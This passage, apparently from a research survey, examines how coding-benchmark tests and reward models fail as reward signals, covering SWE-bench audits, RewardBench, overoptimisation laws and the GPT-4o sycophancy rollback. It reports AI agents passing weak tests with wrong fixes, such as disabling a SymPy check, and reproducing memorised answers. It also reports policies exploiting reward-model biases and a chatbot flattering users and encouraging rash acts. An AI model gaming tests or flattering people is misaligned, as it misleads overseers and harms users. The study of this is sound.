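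The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had passed the tests and their projects had already merged them. METR therefore reports its results in two ways. The share of AI patches that passed the tests was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. After METR divided the merge rate by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness, the gap was 24.2 points. If M is the unadjusted merge rate, then

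M/0.68 − M = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7,

which makes M about 23% and the pass rate about 58%.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| AI patches | about 58% | about 23% |
| Human reference solutions | 100% | 68% |

Maintainers would therefore merge about two in five of the AI patches that passed, compared with about two in three of the human ones.

The adjustment is based on only 47 human changes, so the 68% could easily be off by 13 points either way. The adjusted gap could therefore be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, which is still substantial. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since these were already in their projects. If that made them more lenient, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. The gap varied from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference could come from the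 project or the reviewer.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. How common each reason was varied by model. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly more of its patches, because much of the improvement came from patches that passed the tests but had poor code quality.

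A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), points the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own reviewers then examined 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, however, and finding no acceptable patch among four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%. The faults are more informative:

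| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Code that passed the tests was more likely to work, but other faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. In the 2026 study, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, one of the most common faults, which may partly explain the higher acceptance rate.

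### Finding incorrect patches among those that pass

A maintainer may reject a patch that works. Researchers have run more tests on passing patches to find out how many behave wrongly.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original change modified, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still earn its reward. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of the projects' existing tests on 877 passing patches from three agents. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) were wrong.

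A language model then wrote tests designed to pass on either the agent's patch or the reference solution and fail on the other. These tests showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the reference solution, including 215 that the projects' own tests had not caught. In one case, a user of the mathematics library SymPy had received an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent removed the error by turning off the check under the conditions in the user's report, so SymPy also accepted imaginary coordinates under those conditions.

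A patch can differ from the reference solution without being wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and classed 22 as incorrect, four as correct and 51 as uncertain, often because the issue was not detailed enough to decide. Applying the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches, and adding the errors found only by the projects' own tests, gives an estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong. If all the uncertain patches were also wrong, the estimate would be about 31%.

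Yu and colleagues also used a language model to write extra tests, and two of them reviewed the disagreements. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. This rate comes only from tasks already found to have a weakness, so it is weak evidence about the other 474. They also found faults in the program that reads the test results, which sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test. Correcting the program exposed 79 more wrong patches. A check of a reward function therefore has to cover the software that calculates the reward as well as the tests.

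*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the most aggressive attempt to strengthen existing tests. It adds tests for code that the existing ones never ran. It also uses a language model to write incorrect patches that pass, and then to write tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

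The researchers ran the UTBoost tests on the same 11,041 patches, which allows a direct comparison:

| Added tests | Patches rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS | 2,184 | 19.8% |

The apparent error rate differed by a factor of about 20, even though the patches and the original reward were identical. A low rate may only mean that the added tests were weak, and a high rate may mean that they were too strict, because the language model saw the reference solution when it wrote them. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference solution, and they corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Excluding those 53 tasks would still have left 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

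The researchers examined 100 rejected patches and found that the most common problems were faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). Some rejections are debatable. In one task from the web framework Django, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a database password to text, which matters only if the password is supplied as something else, such as a number. The researchers count this as an error, but a maintainer might reasonably think this case never comes up.

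All these patches came from agents that couldn't see the tests. Training gives a policy many chances to learn what passes, and so does letting an agent revise its work against tests it can see. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review an experiment on the second situation. Agents wrote patches for 449 tasks, revised them against AI-written tests, and then faced hidden tests:

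| Model | Passed visible tests but failed hidden ones, before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

The overall error rates rose only slightly, but the net gain in passing patches consisted mostly of wrong ones. After revision, 22 more patches passed for each model, while the number of wrong patches among those that passed rose by 14 for one model and 13 for the other. An error rate measured before an agent revises its patches against the tests can therefore be too low for the patches it produces afterwards.

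### Correct patches that fail

None of these studies could find under-rating in the original tests, because they began with patches that had passed. OpenAI instead had its model o3 attempt every SWE-bench Verified task 64 times, then audited 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

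The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests require something the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

A task from the code checker Pylint has the first flaw. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. A SymPy task has the second flaw. The original change fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent mentions only one. The reference solutions to both tasks pass, because the Pylint solution uses the expected function name and the SymPy solution fixes all three issues.

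The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed and where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. Even if every other task is sound, that is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the changes behind them. Those merges are good evidence that the reference solutions are acceptable, but little evidence that the tests grade other solutions fairly.

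METR found much less under-rating. When its maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that failed the tests, they found valid patches for only one of 27 issues. These patches were not a random sample, so they don't give a reliable rate of under-rating for the benchmark. METR's standard was also stricter, because maintainers could reject a patch that worked but failed an unfair test if it was too untidy to merge.

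Even AI-written patches can hide this kind of error if the agent has seen the answer, because a patch that copies details from the answer can pass an unfair test and make the test look fair. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some reference solutions or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify, but the model's written reasoning included its name and the Django version that introduced it.

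OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each of those. They judged 249 tasks (34.1% of all public tasks) to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200 (27.4%).

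This audit covered both the strictness and the coverage of the tests, so it could find correct fixes that fail as well as wrong fixes that pass. According to the engineers, the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. The figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1%. Such errors are probably harder to notice, since a wrong patch that passes doesn't leave a failure to investigate.

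### What a maintainer's verdict measures

One objection to METR's results is that maintainers judge style as well as correctness. A rejection for poor style does not show that the tests are wrong if a company only wants code that works. But if it wants code that a project can keep and build on, the tests leave out part of the goal, and training on them does not reward an agent for improving that part. Cognition, which makes coding agents, cites METR's findings in *Introducing FrontierCode* to support a benchmark that also grades quality. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark scores each patch against a weighted list of criteria and gives zero to any patch that fails an essential one. Those criteria are also a reward function, so they need checking on the same range of patches.

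Reviewers also disagree about correctness. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62.4%). If we apply the same calculation as for the judges of the racing game, each developer would be wrong about 9% of the time. That is close to the 11% of passing patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated to be wrong.

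Records of real merge decisions would provide far more data, but people may judge a patch differently if they know that AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept human and AI changes without asking for further explanation, once the changes had passed automated checks. For changes that tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at contributions that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Maintainers had closed most of these without comment, and some only because the code looked AI-generated. METR reduced this problem by not revealing who wrote each patch, although maintainers could sometimes have guessed.

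The agents in METR's studies had no chance to respond to a review, whereas human programmers usually revise their work before a project accepts it. METR therefore says that its results do not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. In the 2025 study, its reviewers estimated that the four patches that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes' more work, on tasks that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. Those patches had already received full marks on the tests, so if training stops at that point, the agent gets no reward for doing the remaining work.

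## Language reward models checked on other models' responses

Developers use reward models for open-ended writing because no program can decide which of two pieces of advice is more useful, though one can run code and check the result. They usually check a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed, public set of test cases. Each case has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The reward model scores both responses, and its accuracy is the share of cases in which the preferred response scores higher.

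Most reward models learn from the same kind of pair. Their training assumes that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Accuracy on new pairs therefore measures what the reward model learned to do, but only on the responses in the benchmark. The policy that will train on the reward usually wrote few or none of them.

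### Where the pairs come from

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), drew on existing data sets. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that many of its wrong responses were artificial. They built one set from human votes and another from answers that a program can mark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) selected pairs in which people had voted for the shorter response.

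| Test set | Who wrote the responses | How the researchers formed the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics part | People wrote the correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong ones | They set a correct solution against a wrong one |
| Frick and colleagues, human votes | 20 leading models | Users voted between two anonymous responses to their own prompt |
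| Frick and colleagues, marked answers | Four models | They set correct answers against wrong ones by the same model to the same prompt |
| RewardBench 2 | 20 models and some people | They set one correct response against three wrong ones in most parts |
| Arena-StyleConflict (Liu and colleagues) | Models on a public voting site | They kept pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter response |

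### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six parts. About 70% are unpublished prompts that people typed into a chatbot. Malik and colleagues checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models, because shared prompts could make the benchmark look better at predicting results on those tests than it is.

In five of the six parts, a reward model must score the one correct response above all three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25%. The sixth part, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Here every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right answers.

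The table shows where the wrong responses came from, with the scores of the reward model that had the highest average in the paper.

| Part | Prompts | Source of the wrong responses | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary mistakes, and mistakes that models made on instruction | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Ordinary failures to obey a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
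| Mathematics | 183 | Ordinary wrong answers | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Ordinary failures, and failures that the researchers provoked with special instructions | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Good answers to a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers that the researchers prepared with help from AI models | 81.2 |

The two lowest scores are in the parts that contain only ordinary mistakes. Those tasks may be harder, but the factuality part allows a more direct comparison because Malik and colleagues built several versions of it. They found that reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong responses were ordinary mistakes, and that errors a model had been instructed to make were easier to spot. A benchmark full of deliberate errors can therefore overstate how well a reward model will detect the mistakes a policy makes by itself.

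It also matters which model wrote the responses. Reward models start out as ordinary language models. Malik and colleagues tested them on 977 prompts with responses from eight models and found that they tend to favour text from the model they started as, or from closely related models. A benchmark with responses from only one model could therefore give an advantage to reward models built from that model or a closely related one, which is one reason RewardBench 2 uses responses from many models.

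### Good at selecting, poor at training

Malik and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in two uses. The first was best-of-n selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models got so many answers right that the selection hardly mattered.

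The second use was training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly samples new responses from the policy and adjusts the policy to raise their scores. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on 17 reward models and measured its average result on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training.

They call 12 of these reward models "on-policy", an unusual use of the term. They mean that the reward model was built from the same family of models as the policy, regardless of who wrote the benchmark's responses. The 12 also learned from prompts like those in the PPO training. The table below labels such reward models "matched" and gives the average for each group.

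| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| Matched, but deliberately poor | 3 | 23.2 | 36.8 | 49.5 |
| From a different family | 3 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Same family, different training prompts | 2 | 66.5 | 49.6 | 57.8 |

(The last two columns cover different sets of tests, so they cannot be compared with each other.)

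The reward models from a different family scored highest on the benchmark and selected responses best, but they trained worse policies than the matched reward models did. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, raised the policy's result only from 54.1 to 54.5.

Even among the 12 matched reward models, the benchmark was mainly useful for detecting bad ones. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was 0.88 for all 12, but −0.26 without the three deliberately poor models. The remaining nine had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, yet their policies all finished within 1.2 points. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so a policy that improved and then got worse would still look good in these results.

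Best-of-16 selection and PPO used the same starting policy. The reward models from a different family were good at choosing among that policy's responses, so they were probably weak at judging responses that the policy wrote only after training had changed it. The experiment does not prove this, but changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not remove the gap. Four other test sets, including both by Frick and colleagues, showed the same pattern.

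The researchers advise developers to train their own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using that reward model itself.

### Asking people about the trained models

Frick and colleagues asked people to judge policies trained with different reward models. They used each of nine reward models, most of which had high scores on the original RewardBench, to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

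The best reward model produced a policy rated 1216, and the worst produced one rated 1172. On the usual scale for such ratings, the first policy would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine reward models gave no measurable improvement over the untrained model, which was rated 1178.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. This does not mean that a high score is harmful, because all nine models were already strong and the remaining differences between them may have reflected how well they fitted the benchmark. Accuracy on the researchers' own 16,038 human votes was a much better predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.77.

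The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and reported which worked best, which tends to favour measures that did well by chance. The votes in the test set came from the same site as the final votes, so the two groups of voters probably had similar tastes. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the two reward models that came first and second, although the voters did not know which model was which.

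Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score on its weakest category of prompt often predicted the result better than its average score did. Using low category scores raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites results like this to support leaderboards that show weaknesses instead of hiding them in an average.

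Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Before this training, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them once. This made the test easier in one respect, because the reward models never had to rank anything the policy wrote later. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well they would work with a changing policy.

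### Which pairs make a useful test

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways to build a test set. They used mathematics problems, where correctness leaves little room for disagreement about which response is better. For each of 14 reward models, they measured overoptimisation by choosing the best of up to 1,024 solutions and comparing the reward model's scores with the true results. This took more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so a small test set that predicted the outcome would save a lot of computation.

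The table shows how well some of the test designs predicted the degree of overoptimisation, measured by r², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One by a person | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
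| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

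The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics part, which pairs correct human-written solutions with wrong machine-written ones. The two also differ in length. People skip steps they do in their heads, and their solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 407 for machine-written ones. A reward model can therefore do well or badly on these pairs because it favours shorter or longer solutions. Rewriting the human solutions in a machine's step-by-step style removed much of this difference and raised r² from 0.25 to 0.82 when the wrong solutions came from random models.

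Including wrong solutions from different models also helped, because they were likely to contain different mistakes. Three versions of the same wrong solution added little because they all contained the same mistake.

More wrong solutions also make the test stricter. If a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, the correct solution will score higher than all nine wrong ones only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Kim and colleagues measured overoptimisation using best-of-n selection, which is strict in the same way, and this probably explains part of the high r².

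They warn against choosing a test only because it predicts overoptimisation well. One design had an r² of almost 0.9 with overoptimisation but 0.74 with the results of PPO training, where another design reached 0.83.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) found only a weak positive relationship between reward model accuracy and training results in a synthetic setting. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. According to the paper's slides, collecting more responses per prompt was more useful than adding prompts for a fixed budget.

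Accuracy is so uninformative partly because it gives every pair the same weight, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that errors affect training in different ways and are not always harmful. For example, misjudging two responses that the policy almost never writes may have no effect, but over-rating a common bad habit can spread it to every response.

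### Pairs in which style and quality conflict

In an ordinary sample, good responses are often longer and better formatted than bad ones. A reward model based only on length can therefore score well, just as one based only on elapsed time can score well on videos of successful robots. Pairs in which the plainer response is better are needed to expose this shortcut.

Liu and colleagues built such a set, Arena-StyleConflict, from 140,000 recorded votes on the Chatbot Arena site. They selected pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, such as headings and lists, but the voter clearly preferred the shorter one. They then sampled 1,000 of these pairs.

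Five reward models agreed with the voters on between 20% and 51% of these pairs, averaging 33%. Four of the five did worse than chance. The same five averaged 53% on a similar test, the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark.

Like other hand-picked sets, this one cannot give an ordinary error rate. A rule that always chose the longer response would score 0% here, and a rule that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. Selecting pairs by their votes also collects mistaken votes. Suppose people really prefer the longer response in 70% of ordinary pairs, and 15% of votes go to the wrong response by accident. Votes for the shorter response then make up

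0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 36%

of the total, and 0.105/0.36, or 29%, of them are accidents. Even a perfect reward model would score only 71% on pairs chosen in this way. That is still far above 33%, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result.

The bias also appeared in training. Liu and colleagues took the reward model with the lowest score on the conflict pairs (20%) and used it to train two small policies. An AI judge rated the responses. One policy, Qwen3-4B, went from an average of 274 words per response to 331, while its quality rating hardly changed (4.24 to 4.29 out of 10). The researchers then edited the reward model to make it less sensitive to style, which raised its score on the conflict pairs to 56%. Qwen3-4B trained with the edited version averaged 285 words and was rated 4.53. For the other policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the edit shortened responses without improving their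 quality.

A conflict set can only reveal a bias that someone has thought of. Liu and colleagues considered seven features, including length, confidence and agreement with the user. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Pairs that differ in length or formatting would not necessarily expose that bias, and few people would think to test for it.

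### More accurate judges, weaker policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison of test accuracy and training results. Its reward models were language models that read two short stories and picked the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The models that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate at all five sizes tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

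The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing policies. In each round, the current policy wrote two new stories for every prompt and the judge chose between them. A larger reference judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories, rated the policies during training. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating, although the uncertainty intervals excluded zero in only five of the eight.

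More training could also make a judge less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the earlier version produced a better policy.

The accuracy test used stories that people had written for Reddit, whereas during training the judges compared stories by a policy that was changing in response to their verdicts. This difference may explain why the rankings reversed, but Raychev and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it does, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

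The reference judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but those pairs were also human stories, so nobody knows how well it judged the policies' output. In one of the highly rated verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. When a different AI model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the verdict-only story 42 times, close to an even split. The study is good evidence that accuracy on one set of stories need not predict training results as scored by a fixed reference judge, but much weaker evidence that people would prefer the verdict-only policies.

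### Why a fixed test set goes out of date

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a reward model can become less accurate as the policy is trained, even though the reward model itself doesn't change. In the standard procedure, the starting policy, π₁, writes pairs of responses, people label them, and the reward model learns from the labels. L₁(θ) is the average error of a reward model with settings θ on pairs that π₁ writes. With unlimited data, training finds the settings θ₁ that minimize L₁.

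After some training the policy has become πᵢ, which writes different responses. The error that matters now is Lᵢ, the average on pairs from πᵢ, and some other settings θᵢ make it smallest. By definition,

Lᵢ(θ₁) ≥ Lᵢ(θᵢ).

The two sides are generally equal only at the start, when the policies are the same. Labelling more of the starting policy's responses cannot close the gap, because it only makes the estimate of θ₁ more precise.

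A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose responses get better as they grow to 200 words and worse after that, and the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The starting policy writes more than 200 words just 1% of the time, so the reward model learns "longer is better" and orders at least 98% of the policy's pairs correctly. Training on this reward makes the responses longer. Once they all exceed 200 words, the reward model orders every pair wrongly, but its accuracy on the original test set of the starting policy's responses is still at least 98%.

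Real reward models are much less crude, but the inequality applies to any reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy slows the change but does not stop it. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model from time to time, giving more weight to the old labelled pairs whose responses the current policy would be most likely to write.

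Another approach is to keep training the reward model on the policy's current responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this without new human labels. It labels a response good if it scores above the reward model's expected average for that prompt, and bad if it scores below. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. But if the reward model scores a new kind of response too highly, the method labels that response good and reinforces the mistake. New responses can therefore update a test set only if people or another independent source judge them.

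### Prompts matter too

A test set can also be unsuitable because of its prompts, even if it has the right kind of responses. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, the two reward models trained on different prompts produced weaker policies than the matched group, even though their average benchmark score was higher.

Benchmark builders leave out many prompts for practical reasons. Arena-StyleConflict contains only English exchanges with a single question and no code. Malik and colleagues excluded some categories of safety prompt, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person, because people disagree about the right response. This makes the labels more reliable, but the score doesn't measure how well a reward model judges responses to the excluded prompts.

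A gap of this kind affected ChatGPT in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's underlying model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and in May it described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

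The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable responses. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say how much the new ratings alone had contributed.

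The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

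The user trial was a particularly weak check on the new reward signal, because both depended on what users liked at the time. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, it will probably also make the new version look better in a trial. A more useful test would have included prompts from people who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash, and had someone else judge the responses.

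## Searching for the responses a reward model rates highest

An ordinary test set contains hardly any of the responses that a reward model scores highest, so it is a poor check on those scores. Training moves the policy towards these responses. They are also more likely to be overrated, since a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it.

Engineers can therefore check the top of the range separately by running best-of-n on many prompts and asking people to judge only the winners. Scoring takes little compute, so 300 human judgments can cover 300,000 responses if each winner comes from a group of 1,000. If people find nothing bad among 300 winners, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate for best-of-1,000 selection on similar prompts. This limit doesn't apply to stronger selection or to a trained policy.

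### How the winner's error grows

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an independent error. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error. This model orders about 85% of pairs of responses correctly.

We now add a rare fault. One response in 1,000 has a quality of −2 but gets a score of 8, higher than any ordinary response is likely to get. The table shows what best-of-n selects on average, first without the fault and then with it.

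| Responses to choose from | Winner's error | Winner's quality | Winner's quality with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 2.90 | −0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 3.44 | −2.00 |

Without the fault, the winner's error still grows as more responses are compared, even though errors average zero over all responses. On average, it makes up a fifth of the winner's score for any number of responses, because it contributes a fifth of the variance (0.25 out of 1.25). The score overstates the winner's quality, but choosing from more responses still improves that quality.

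With the fault, quality peaks at roughly 80 responses and then collapses. The fault lowers accuracy on random pairs only from 85.2% to 85.1%, too little for a benchmark of a few thousand pairs to detect reliably.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general version of the first result. If quality follows a bell curve, and the errors are independent of it and either follow a bell curve too or are small, true quality always rises with the score. In their experiments true quality eventually fell, so they concluded that something besides mild random error was involved. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

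### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring true quality at every stage of training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised each proxy's score, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

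They measured how far the policy had moved using KL divergence, which is 0 for the starting policy and grows as the new policy's responses become less typical of it. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these curves fit the change in gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

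Here α determines the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the curve peaks at a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 responses. Losing all the gain would take a KL of 25, or about 200 billion responses, so in practice best-of-n may never reach the worst of the decline. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each step starts from a policy that earlier steps have already changed.

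Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

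*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clear formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain grows with

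√min(K, ln M),

where K is the KL allowed and M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit. Data helps slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%.

The researchers tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that the peak score grows slowly with M. They also located each peak using the gold scores, which a developer would not have. They did not train any policies or use human judgments.

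The 2026 story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues did train policies, which also got worse after a peak. In one run with a judge that wrote out its reasoning, the policy's rating from the reference judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. In the eight matched comparisons, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points after their peak, while those trained with verdict-only judges lost an average of 60.

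A larger policy may also reach its peak sooner. With a reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and a 4-billion-parameter one after about 320. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL, and the larger one moved less far in the same number of steps. The two studies used different training methods and different kinds of reward model, so it is unclear why their results differ.

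### Scoring every possible one-token response

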